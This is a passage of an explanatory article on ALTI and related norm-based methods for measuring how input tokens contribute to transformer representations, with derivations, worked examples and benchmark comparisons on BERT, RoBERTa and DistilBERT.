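# ALTI and the norm-based decomposition of transformer token representations

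## From attention weights to vector norms, 2020–2021

ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) estimates how much each token of an input text contributes to the vectors that a transformer computes from that text. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced ALTI and tested it on BERT and two closely related models. These models read a whole passage at once, and researchers adapt them to tasks such as sentiment classification. Most of ALTI's machinery comes from work in 2020 and 2021 on a problem that attention weights had only seemed to solve.

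### What an encoder layer does to a token

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers called its token representation, which each layer updates. In BERT-base, the vector has 768 entries and there are 12 layers. Before the first layer, the vector encodes little beyond the token's identity and position. After the last layer, it also contains information about the rest of the text, enough for a classifier to predict the sentiment of a whole review from only the vector for a special token at the start of the input.

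Each encoder layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms each token's vector separately. The attention block contains several heads (12 per layer in BERT-base). For the token at position $i$, a head computes a query vector from $x_i$ and a key vector from every $x_j$, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and converts the results into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, positive numbers that sum to 1 over $j$. It also multiplies every $x_j$ by a learned matrix to get a value vector, and outputs the average of these value vectors weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$. A second learned matrix maps each head's output back to full width, and the layer sums the results.

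The residual connection then adds the incoming vector $x_i$, unchanged, to the attention output. Layer normalization, the last step in the block, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, rescales each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned bias. The feed-forward network that follows consists of two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them, and it has its own residual connection and layer normalization. It moves no information between positions, and the analyses of 2020 and 2021 omit it.

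Attention weights alone are not enough to identify which input tokens contributed to a vector inside a transformer. A weight does not measure the size of the vector it multiplies. Abnar (2020) explains in *attention flow* that attention to a vector is the same as attention to an input token only in the first layer, because the vectors in later layers are already mixtures. Two groups took up these two problems separately in the same year.

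### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, started from a rearrangement. A head applies its value matrix and its output matrix one after the other, so one can merge them into a single map $f$ and write the head's output as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O.$$

The output is a sum of vectors, one per input token. If one token has weight 0.6 and an $f(x_j)$ of length 0.5, it adds a vector of length 0.3. Another token with weight 0.2 and an $f(x_j)$ of length 4 adds a vector of length 0.8, so ranking the two by weight puts them in the wrong order. Norm-based analysis scores token $j$ by $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, the Euclidean length of the vector it adds. For a layer with many heads, it sums the heads' vectors for token $j$ before taking the length, so that vectors pointing in opposite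 directions cancel.

In BERT-base, $\|f(x)\|$ varies moderately. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, its standard deviation within a head averages 22% of its mean. This variation matters because some tokens tend to have shorter vectors when they get more attention weight. BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a text segment, gets remarkably large weights. This had been a puzzle because Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that changing those weights doesn't affect BERT's predictions of masked words. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and $\|f(x)\|$ for separator tokens, compared with −0.34 for the special token at the start, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for everything else. The separator therefore contributes little once vector length is taken into account. This fits a guess by Clark's group that attention to the separator works as a "no-op",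 a place for a head's weight to go when the text holds nothing relevant to that head.

Common words show a similar pattern. The group ranked words by frequency in BERT's training text, with rank 1 for the most common, and compared the ranks with each word's average norm and average weight. The correlation was 0.75 for the norm and 0.06 for the weight, so rarer words tend to have longer vectors but about the same weights as common ones. Excluding special tokens and punctuation changes the correlations to 0.69 and 0.28, so those few tokens account for part of the contrast.

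As an external check on these single-model results, the group trained German-to-English translation systems and matched each English word to the source word with the highest weight or the highest norm. They then compared the matches with reference alignments. In the best layer, under the more favourable of two ways of pairing words, the error rate was 25.0% with norms and 29.8% with weights, though the weight-based rate had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across training runs. The dedicated alignment program fast_align had an error rate of 28.4%.

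In many current models, the first token of the input draws much of the attention, as the separator token does, and is called an attention sink. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the value vectors of sinks are three to ten times shorter than typical ones in the same head. Models that handle images also have sinks among their image tokens. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that, in the model families with full attention it covers, these sinks receive 29% to 77% of the attention within the image and contribute 3% to 16% of the output's length.

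### Rollout and its one-half

Norms improve the interpretation of a single layer, but they don't show what $x_j$ consists of by the time it reaches a later layer, such as layer 8. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) addressed that problem using raw attention weights.

Picture a graph with one node for each token at each layer, and an edge from every node to every node in the layer below. Label each edge with the attention weight, averaged over heads, and treat the label as the proportion of information that passes along the edge. The influence that travels along one path is then the product of its labels, and the total influence of an input token is the sum over all paths that lead up from it. With three tokens, the first token's influence on its own vector two layers up is

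$$A^{2}_{11}A^{1}_{11} + A^{2}_{12}A^{1}_{21} + A^{2}_{13}A^{1}_{31},$$

which is exactly an entry of the matrix product $A^2A^1$. So there is no need to enumerate paths. One multiplies the layers' matrices together, and the result is attention rollout.

Attention weights don't account for the residual connection. To include it, Abnar and Zuidema wrote a layer as $V_{l+1} = V_l + AV_l = (A+I)V_l$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each row of $A+I$ sums to 2, so they used $0.5A + 0.5I$ to make the proportions sum to 1. The one-half comes from this normalization rather than from a measurement, and the equation omits the value and output matrices, which determine the length of the attention term relative to the residual term.

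Rollout, which ALTI later adopted, did much better than raw attention in Abnar and Zuidema's main test. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, replaced the input tokens one at a time with an "unknown" token, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the final layer, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. The advantage nearly disappeared when DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, classified the sentiment of film reviews. The correlations with input gradients, another measure of importance, were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes a maximum flow. It matched rollout in the final layer and beat it in the middle ones, but the computation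 it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length, while rollout's grows with the square.

Abnar and Zuidema noticed that in rollout the residual connections "fade away" in the higher layers. This is unavoidable with the one-half, because the share that travels straight up through residual connections halves at every layer. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested the constant in current language models. They estimated a separate attention share $\lambda_t$ for each layer, used $(1-\lambda_t)I + \lambda_tA^{(t)}$ in place of the fixed mixture, and compared the result with the measured influence of each input position. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, their version cut the average discrepancy by about 85% relative to the fixed one-half, and by about as much relative to rollout with no residual term (from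 0.62 to 0.09). They also proved, under some boundedness assumptions, that in models where each token draws only on itself and earlier ones, any fixed positive attention share makes rollout collapse onto the first token as depth grows without limit. These results make the one-half hard to defend, but the comparison concerns average profiles by position, so it doesn't show whether a better constant would rank the tokens of a particular sentence correctly.

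### The whole attention block as one sum

By then a way to calculate the balance had existed for five years. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the sum of vectors from attention to the whole attention block. In the notation that Ferrando and colleagues use, with column vectors and $A^h_{ij}$ for the attention weight in head $h$, the block computes

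$$y_i = \mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_h W_O^h \sum_j A^h_{ij} W_V^h x_j + b_O + x_i\Big).$$

Start by swapping the two sums, so that everything token $j$ supplies to position $i$, through all heads, stands together:

$$y_i = \mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_j \sum_h W_O^h A^h_{ij} W_V^h x_j + b_O + x_i\Big).$$

Layer normalization looks like an obstacle here, because it isn't linear. But most of it is. Subtracting the mean of a vector's entries is a linear operation, and so is multiplying each entry by its learned factor. Call the two together $L$. Then for any vector $u$

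$$\mathrm{LN}(u) = \frac{1}{\sigma(u)}Lu + \beta,$$

where $\sigma(u)$ is the standard deviation of the entries and $\beta$ the learned bias. For a given input, $\sigma(u)$ is just a number. So $L$ passes through the sum. Writing $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation at position $i$, we get

$$y_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \frac{1}{\sigma_i}Lb_O + \beta,$$

$$T_i(x_j) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\sigma_i}L\displaystyle\sum_h W_O^h A^h_{ij} W_V^h x_j & \text{if } j \neq i,\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{\sigma_i}L\Big(\displaystyle\sum_h W_O^h A^h_{ij} W_V^h x_j + x_i\Big) & \text{if } j = i. \end{cases}$$

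The $j = i$ term includes the residual vector because that vector comes from position $i$. The score for token $j$ is again the length of its transformed vector, $c_{ij} = \|T_i(x_j)\|_2$.

The block's output is exactly the sum of the transformed vectors and two bias terms, which belong to no token and are left out of the norm-based analysis. The value vectors also have a bias. Kobayashi and colleagues keep it inside $f$, so each token gets a portion of it according to its attention weight, while Ferrando and colleagues omit it for simplicity.

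The decomposition is exact only for this input, though, because it holds fixed the attention weights and $\sigma_i$, which both depend on the tokens. Deleting token $j$ removes $T_i(x_j)$, but it also changes every other term in the sum, because the softmax redistributes that token's weight over the remaining tokens and $\sigma_i$ changes. The decomposition therefore shows what went into the vector, but it can't be used to determine what the vector would have been for a different text.

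Replacing vectors with their lengths also discards their directions. Suppose three transformed vectors are $(3, 0)$, $(-2.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their sum is $(0.5, 1)$. Measured by length, the first two account for 46% and 38% of the total and the third for 15%, although the first two nearly cancel and the third supplies most of the sum.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that direction matters in practice. In four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they zeroed the value vectors of the tokens that various scores ranked highest or lowest, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Raw attention weights were the worst at identifying which tokens mattered, weight times norm was better, and a score that also counts how far each vector points along the output was best. They did not remove attention sinks in this comparison. They disagree with the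 "no-op" reading of sinks because they found that sink vectors point against those of the other tokens and actively reduce what attention adds. The 2020 case for including vector norms therefore holds up in models far from BERT, as does the objection that length alone isn't enough. ALTI had addressed that objection in 2022 by scoring each transformed vector by its distance to the output.

### How much context does a layer mix in?

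With the transformed vectors in hand, Kobayashi and colleagues could measure context mixing, the entry of information from other tokens into a token's representation. Their context-mixing ratio compares the length of what the other tokens supply with the length of what the token's own position supplies:

$$r_i = \frac{\big\|\sum_{j\neq i} T_i(x_j)\big\|}{\big\|\sum_{j\neq i} T_i(x_j)\big\| + \|T_i(x_i)\|}.$$

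They computed it for the whole block, and computed analogous ratios for narrower analyses. These are the means on Wikipedia text for BERT-base and for RoBERTa-base, a retrained variant of BERT:

| Basis of the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Norms, attention alone | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights with rollout's fixed one-half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
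| Norms, attention and residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Norms, whole attention block | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The 48.6% is half of 97.1%, as the formula guarantees, so it isn't a finding. The 18.8% is calculated from the vectors and is far lower. Individual tokens range from 1.3% to 61.3%, but the mean is stable. It averages 17.5% across 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. At masked positions, the ratio in the middle and deep layers is 19–30%, against 15–20% overall, which makes sense because BERT has to work out the hidden word from context.

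Nearly all of the drop in the mixing ratio from 85.2% comes from the residual connection, so $x_i$ must be much longer than what attention adds to it. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to large weights tending to fall on short vectors, as with the separator, and to the map $f$ shrinking its inputs, by their estimate to 0.88 of their length on average in BERT-base. The shrinking can't be the general explanation, because they estimate that $f$ stretches its inputs to 1.30 times their length on average in RoBERTa-base, which mixes even less.

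The 18.8% figure is the fresh context that one attention block adds. It is a bad estimate of how much context the vector contains, so it doesn't show that BERT barely uses context. The group does connect its result with reports that one can remove or flatten many heads' attention patterns with little loss in performance. But Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) object in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that the residual term dominates the ratio and that the vector it carries is already contextualized. This seems right, because at layer 8, $x_i$ has been through seven rounds of mixing, and the ratio counts all of it as coming from position $i$, as if it were still the original word. Mohebbi and colleagues' own method, Value Zeroing, leaves the residual connection intact.

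Multiplying across layers fixes much of this. Rescaling each layer's scores so that every row sums to 1 gives a contribution matrix $C$, which can replace $0.5A + 0.5I$ in rollout. The credit that layer 8 gives to position $i$ is then multiplied by row $i$ of the product for layers 1 to 7, which distributes it among the input tokens that contributed to that vector. If each of 12 layers kept 81.2% at its own position, only $0.812^{12}$, about 8%, would stay there through every layer, though some of the other 92% would leave and come back. With the 51.4% implied by rollout's assumption, the figure would be 0.03%. So even when the ratio is low in every layer, most of the final vector's content can come from other tokens.

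The repair works only for the stack as a whole, and scores for a single layer keep the flaw. Mohebbi and colleagues found that ALTI and GlobEnc, another 2022 method that multiplies norm-based scores, benefit from rollout but don't seem to give good scores for individual layers without it. Multiplying the scores also assumes that each token's share of a vector stays the same in whatever that vector contributes to higher layers. If 30% of $x_j$ comes from token $m$, then 30% of whatever $x_j$ contributes higher up counts as coming from $m$. But a value matrix preserves some directions and suppresses others, so a head may draw from $x_j$ exactly the part that came from $m$, or none of it. The product also leaves out the feed-forward network between attention blocks, which can be just as selective.

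## ALTI's score and its aggregation across layers, 2022

Ferrando and colleagues presented ALTI in December 2022 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. They kept Kobayashi and colleagues' transformed vectors but replaced length as the measure of each vector, because length ignores direction and a few unusually large entries can dominate it.

### Two objections to length

The objection about direction starts from the observation that the transformed vectors entering the sum point in many directions, while the output vectors crowd together. The usual measure of this crowding is anisotropy, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so vectors spread evenly over all directions have an anisotropy of 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized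 Word Representations?*, found anisotropy in every layer of BERT above the input and described the vectors as lying in a narrow cone. In GPT-2, the average similarity was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If outputs lie in a cone and transformed vectors don't, a long transformed vector can be at right angles to the output it contributes to, or point against it.

The other objection is that Euclidean length squares each entry before adding, so large entries count disproportionately. In a vector with 768 entries, one of them 20 and the rest 0.5, the large entry contributes 68% of the squared length.

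*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found outlier entries at two positions in BERT-base, 308 and 381, and traced them to abnormally large factors and biases in the layer normalization that ends each layer. The residual connection carries those entries into the next attention block, where they can inflate the length of $T_i(x_i)$.

The two objections are largely the same one, at least on the output side, because the cone is mostly an effect of a few coordinates. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributes to anisotropy. In layer 11 of BERT, anisotropy was 0.51, and one coordinate contributed 88% of it. In the last layer of RoBERTa, it was 0.75, and two coordinates contributed more than 90%. After they removed five coordinates from each layer's vectors, anisotropy was at most 0.25 in every layer of the four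 transformers they tested.

Outside a couple of layers, these entries distort Euclidean distance in BERT less than one might expect. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the most variable entry and checked how well the remaining 767 could reproduce the distances between pairs of tokens. The reduced vectors explained at least 92% of the variance in layers 1 to 9, 76% in layer 10, 43% in layer 11 and 99% in layer 12. This is only indirect evidence about ALTI, because it concerns distances between the finished vectors of different tokens, and because a large entry that barely varies would lengthen every vector without showing up in the test.

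The outliers also affect BERT's predictions, so it would be wrong to treat them as noise. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the entries that dominate cosine similarity have little influence on GPT-2's predictions, but that this mismatch is milder in BERT. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed both outlier positions in all 12 layers of BERT-base, the model's loss on masked words (lower is better) rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing random pairs of other positions gave 2.31. Accuracy on a sentiment task fell by 20.8 points from 92.5%, but by only 1.7 points when they zeroed the positions before training the model on the task. Giving these coordinates less weight in a score is therefore a choice about what counts, and the best defence of it is that two coordinates shouldn't outweigh the other 766.

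### From a distance to a share

ALTI measures how far each transformed vector is from the output:

$$d_{ij} = \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1.$$

The subscript 1 stands for Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries without squaring them. In the 768-entry example, the entry of 20 makes up 5% of the Manhattan length.

A small distance should mean a large contribution, so the formula has to turn the scale around:

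$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ik})}.$$

The term $\|y_i\|_1$ is the distance from the output to the zero vector. A token that supplies nothing has a zero vector, so it scores exactly 0. A token gets a positive score only if its vector is closer to the output than the zero vector is, and the cut-off sets all other scores to 0. Dividing by the row's total makes the shares at each position sum to 1, so they can be compared across positions whose output vectors differ in length.

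Suppose three tokens supply the transformed vectors $(3,2)$, $(2,0)$ and $(-1,2)$, and there are no biases. The output is their sum, $(4,4)$, which has a Manhattan length of 8.

| Token | Transformed vector | Share by Euclidean length | Distance to output | 8 minus distance | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | 0.46 | 3 | 5 | 0.625 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0.26 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 0.29 | 7 | 1 | 0.125 |

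The second and third tokens change places. The third vector is longer, but part of its length leads away from the output.

In this example, Euclidean distance in the same formula would rank the tokens as Manhattan distance does, but an outlier can make the two disagree. Suppose the output is $(10,1,1,1,1)$, the sum of $(6,0,0,0,0)$ from the first token and $(4,1,1,1,1)$ from the second. The first token supplies most of the large entry and nothing else, and it gets 58% of the credit with Euclidean distance but 43% with Manhattan distance. The large entry still makes up 10 of the 14 units of Manhattan length, but it no longer determines the ranking by itself. Ferrando and colleagues tested the choice of distance in their ablations, experiments that swap out one part of a method at a time.

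### What happens in each coordinate

Manhattan distance is a sum over coordinates, so the score before the cut-off is one too. Write $t$ for a transformed vector and $y$ for the output. Then

$$\|y\|_1 - \|y - t\|_1 = \sum_k \big(|y_k| - |y_k - t_k|\big),$$

and where $y_k$ is positive, each term is

$$|y_k| - |y_k - t_k| = \begin{cases} t_k & \text{if } t_k \le y_k,\\ 2y_k - t_k & \text{if } t_k > y_k. \end{cases}$$

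When $y_k$ is negative, the same rule applies with the signs reversed. A token's score in coordinate $k$ rises by one for each unit its value moves from zero towards $y_k$, and falls by one for each unit it moves from zero in the opposite direction. Past $y_k$, the score falls by one for each further unit, reaching zero at $2y_k$ and becoming negative beyond that. In the table, the first token scores $3 + 2 = 5$, the second $2 + 0 = 2$ and the third $-1 + 2 = 1$.

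Those three scores add up to 8, the Manhattan length of the output. This always happens when there are no biases, no vector overshoots the output in any coordinate, and no token's score is negative. A token's ALTI share is then the fraction of the output's Manhattan length that the token supplies. When any of these conditions fails, the share is harder to interpret.

The penalty for overshoot sometimes gives a sensible answer. For the earlier vectors $(3,0)$, $(-2.5,0)$ and $(0,1)$, ALTI gives all the credit to the third, whereas length favours the first two, which nearly cancel. The answer is less sensible for $(6,6)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-3,-3)$, which add up to $(4,4)$. The first vector points the same way as the second and is six times as long, but its share is only twice as large, 0.67 against 0.33, because it overshoots the sum.

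The formula leaves the shares undefined when every score is 0. For example, let $T_1 = (8,8)$ and $T_2 = (-4,-4)$, so that $y = (4,4)$. Their distances from $y$ are 8 and 16, and the length of $y$ is 8, so both scores are 0 and each share is zero divided by zero. This example is constructed from the published formula and was not observed in a model. BERT is unlikely to produce such a row, because the residual vector is much longer than what attention adds to it, which usually puts $T_i(x_i)$ close to the output.

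A milder distortion seems more likely. Where a coordinate of the output is zero or close to it, any sizeable entry in a transformed vector counts as overshoot, whatever its sign. If $(1,2)$ and $(3,-2)$ add up to $(4,0)$, the first token supplies a quarter of the output but gets no credit, because its score is $1 - 2 = -1$. With 768 coordinates, many small penalties like this can add up. A token from elsewhere in the sentence, whose vector points only slightly in the output's direction, could lose its whole share.

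The cut-off also gives a score of 0 both to a token that supplies nothing and to one that works against the output. That difference matters for attention sinks, which Cunningham and Cirone found to point against the other tokens' vectors. Losing it is reasonable if the next step is to multiply matrices, because a path through two negative shares would have a positive product, and a token could get a positive score for opposing a vector that opposed the output.

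A smaller problem is that $y_i$ includes the bias terms, so ALTI doesn't measure distance to the sum of the vectors it scores. If two tokens each contribute $-1$ in some coordinate and the bias contributes 3, the output there is 1. That coordinate lowers both tokens' scores because their sign is opposite to the output's, even though the two tokens are the text's entire contribution there.

The score doesn't depend on attention, and Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, restated it for any vector that is a sum of other vectors, under the name "proximity". They score each attention head's vector separately and then add up the shares, whereas ALTI adds up a token's vectors across heads before scoring. The order matters when heads cancel. For example, if the output is $(4,4)$ and two heads supply $(3,3)$ and $(-3,-3)$ from the same token, ALTI gives that token a score of zero.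 Scoring each head separately gives the token a positive share for the first vector and subtracts nothing for the second.

### Multiplying the layers

The shares for one layer form its contribution matrix $C^l$, with one row per output position and one column per incoming position. ALTI combines the layers as rollout does, with these matrices in place of attention weights:

$$R^l = C^l \cdot C^{l-1} \cdot \ldots \cdot C^1.$$

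Entry $(i,j)$ of $R^l$ is the share of position $i$'s representation after layer $l$ that ALTI attributes to input token $j$. The first layer's matrix is on the right in the product because its columns refer to the input tokens themselves.

To continue the example, suppose the row $(0.625, 0.25, 0.125)$ comes from the second layer, and the first layer has the matrix

$$C^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1\\ 0.2 & 0.7 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

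The first input token can reach the output through any of the three vectors in between. Its total is

$$0.625 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.125 \times 0.1 = 0.5625.$$

The same calculation for the other two columns gives 0.275 and 0.1625. The third token's share rose from 0.125 to 0.1625, although its own vector was the smallest contributor, because the first layer had already mixed a tenth of it into each of the other two vectors. The new row still sums to 1, and this holds at any depth because each step only redistributes the row's existing credit.

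*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) extends the same product to translation models, which have a second stack of layers that generates the translation. All the quantities come from a single run of the model, without computing gradients or deleting words. But the number of transformed vectors grows with the square of the text's length, so a passage of 100 tokens needs 10,000 per layer, or 120,000 for the 12 layers of BERT-base.

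$R^L$, the product for all $L$ layers, has a row for every position. Explaining a prediction requires only the row for the position whose vector the model uses to make that prediction. This is the special token at the start of the input in text classification, and the masked position that replaces the verb in the verb-agreement task.

### What the product leaves out

ALTI treats a feed-forward network's output vector as having the same composition as its input. This can't hide a transfer between tokens, but it can hide a change in their proportions. If 60% of the input comes from one token and 40% from another, the output may depend almost entirely on the 40%.

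Adding the feed-forward network as another term in the sum doesn't fix this. Ferrando and Voita do add it, scoring the feed-forward output and the residual vector as two parts of the layer's output. They report that feed-forward blocks generally score higher than attention heads. This is partly because each attention block is split into heads, while each feed-forward block is scored whole. But the feed-forward output and the residual vector come from the same position, so in a token-to-token matrix their shares would add up to 1 on the diagonal, with zeros elsewhere, and multiplying by that matrix changes nothing. To do better, a method would have to trace each token's part of the vector through the network's nonlinear function.

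Later methods handle the gap in different ways. ALTI-Logit, a successor that explains the score a language model gives to a particular next word, keeps the feed-forward blocks as separate terms. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes this score as the sum of what the input tokens contribute through attention and what each feed-forward block contributes at the last position. The feed-forward contributions are not attributed to the input tokens. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* presents Value Zeroing as a remedy for the limited scope of earlier scores because it accounts for every component of an encoder layer.

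ALTI also doesn't account for the classifier. Its final row describes the composition of the last vector, but a classifier may use only a few directions in that vector. If a review called the acting superb and the plot dull, each word's share would be the same whether one wanted to explain the probability of "positive" or of "negative". Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge in the translation paper that their method, unlike gradient-based ones, can't provide a separate explanation for each possible output word.

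## What the 2022 experiments measured and found

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on BERT (2018), RoBERTa (2019) and DistilBERT (2019). All three are encoder models, which don't generate text as today's chatbots do, so the findings may not apply to models that do.

The experiments covered four datasets. Three are for sentiment classification: SST-2 has single sentences from film reviews, IMDB has whole film reviews, and Yelp has reviews of restaurants and other businesses. The fourth tests subject-verb agreement. The model has to fill in the correct form of a masked verb, often despite a distracting noun. In "the keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", the verb should agree with "keys", not "cabinet".

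### Scoring a ranking by deletion

There is no answer key for such a test, because nobody knows which tokens BERT used to classify a review. Ferrando and colleagues relied on two indirect measures of faithfulness that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Both measures take a ranking of the tokens and change the text accordingly. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted class's probability when one removes the top-ranked tokens. Sufficiency is the average fall when one keeps only those tokens:

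$$\text{comp} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}\big(p(x) - p(x\setminus x_{:q})\big), \qquad \text{suff} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}\big(p(x) - p(x_{:q})\big).$$

Here $x_{:q}$ stands for the top $q$ percent of tokens, and $p$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. If the ranking is right, removing the top tokens should lower $p$ a lot, and keeping only those tokens should lower it only slightly. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are therefore better.

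Ferrando and colleagues averaged over cuts of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, while DeYoung and colleagues used 1% instead of 0%. The 0% cut gives the same result for every ranking, so it affects the size of the scores but not their order. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive, which drops to 0.80, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.30 as the top 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens are removed. The falls, including the 0% cut, are 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.65, and comprehensiveness is their average, 0.31.

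### The rival methods

Five of the seven competing methods use gradients, the rates at which the model's output for a class changes as the numbers in a token's input vector change. The simplest uses these rates unchanged. Gradient × input multiplies each rate by the corresponding input number. Integrated gradients averages the rates along a straight path from a neutral baseline input to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two inputs. Each method produces a vector for every token. Its length (ℓ2) or the mean of its entries (μ) can serve as the token's score. The other two competing methods are attention rollout and GlobEnc.

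GlobEnc, which Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues introduced in May 2022, is the method most similar to ALTI. It keeps Kobayashi and colleagues' norms but extends the calculation to the end of the encoder layer, where a second layer normalization follows the feed-forward network. GlobEnc passes each transformed vector through this normalization, takes its length, and multiplies the layers' scores together as rollout does. Like ALTI, it leaves out what the feed-forward network adds to the vector.

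Modarressi and colleagues judged their method by how well it agreed with gradient × input. For BERT on SST-2, the average rank correlation was 0.77 when the calculation included both normalizations, 0.73 when it included neither, and −0.21 when it included only the first. They found that the outlier factors in the two normalizations run in opposite directions, and they suspect the effects partly cancel when both are included.

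The first version of the ALTI paper used a similar test, with the length of the gradient as its reference. For BERT on SST-2, the rank correlation was 0.56 for ALTI, 0.41 for rollout with norms, and −0.03 for rollout with attention weights. Modarressi and colleagues measured −0.21 for the same combination of norms, first normalization and rollout that scored 0.41 here, but they used a different gradient score and their own trained copy of BERT. Agreement with gradients therefore seems an unreliable standard. It also can't show that a method is better than gradients, which the published paper tried to show with the deletion tests.

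### Results for BERT and the other two models

These are the results for BERT, with comprehensiveness before the slash and sufficiency after it:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |
| Integrated gradients (ℓ2) | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| Integrated gradients (μ) | 0.211 / 0.112 | 0.179 / 0.063 | 0.106 / 0.022 | 0.317 / 0.174 |
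| Gradient (ℓ2) | 0.204 / 0.076 | 0.192 / 0.052 | 0.083 / 0.101 | 0.284 / 0.145 |
| Gradient × input (ℓ2) | 0.199 / 0.080 | 0.197 / 0.056 | 0.081 / 0.104 | 0.279 / 0.149 |
| Gradient × input (μ) | 0.207 / 0.073 | 0.213 / 0.054 | 0.087 / 0.098 | 0.285 / 0.145 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |

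ALTI has the best score in every column except Yelp sufficiency, where it ties with one version of integrated gradients at 0.022. It also leads on both measures for all four datasets with RoBERTa and DistilBERT, though some of those leads are small. For DistilBERT on agreement, for example, comprehensiveness is 0.382 for ALTI and 0.372 for integrated gradients.

Ferrando and colleagues report that ALTI beats integrated gradients (ℓ2) by 58% on average in comprehensiveness and by 38% in sufficiency. These figures match the averages over BERT's four datasets. The comprehensiveness gains are 42% on SST-2, 130% on Yelp, 44% on IMDB and 18% on agreement. Without Yelp, the average gain is 35%. The results over all 12 pairs of model and dataset are a fairer summary, with ALTI's comprehensiveness about 39% higher and its sufficiency about 36% lower.

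BERT's comprehensiveness on Yelp is also inconsistent. It is 0.255 in the main table but 0.221 in the table that compares distance measures, although both figures should describe the same method. With 0.221, the gain on Yelp would be 99% and BERT's average gain 51%, and ALTI would still be far ahead of every other method tested.

The scores in the table are suitable for comparing methods within a column, but not for comparing different models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Normalized AOPC*. For short Yelp reviews, they tried every possible order of deletion and found that the best attainable score was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. When they rescaled the scores to account for these limits, the ranking of the models changed considerably, but the ranking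 of explanation methods within each model mostly stayed the same. This supports comparing methods within a model, as the case for ALTI does, though percentage gains are still hard to interpret without knowing the best score each model allows.

The table omits the random-ranking baseline that DeYoung and colleagues include in their results, so it's unclear whether rollout's 0.074 on SST-2 is better than chance. The first version of the ALTI paper helps to explain why rollout does so badly. In the deeper models, rollout's matrices converge until every position has nearly the same scores, with most of the credit on the special tokens at the start and end. Rollout does better on DistilBERT, which has fewer layers, scoring 0.152 on SST-2.

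The table also can't establish that ALTI is the most faithful method available, because it includes no method that estimates importance by changing the input and observing the output. Such methods tend to do well on deletion tests. In DeYoung and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered texts, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention. This advantage is partly built in, because LIME and the test both rely on altered texts. LIME also needs many runs of the model, while ALTI needs one.

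### Which change made the difference

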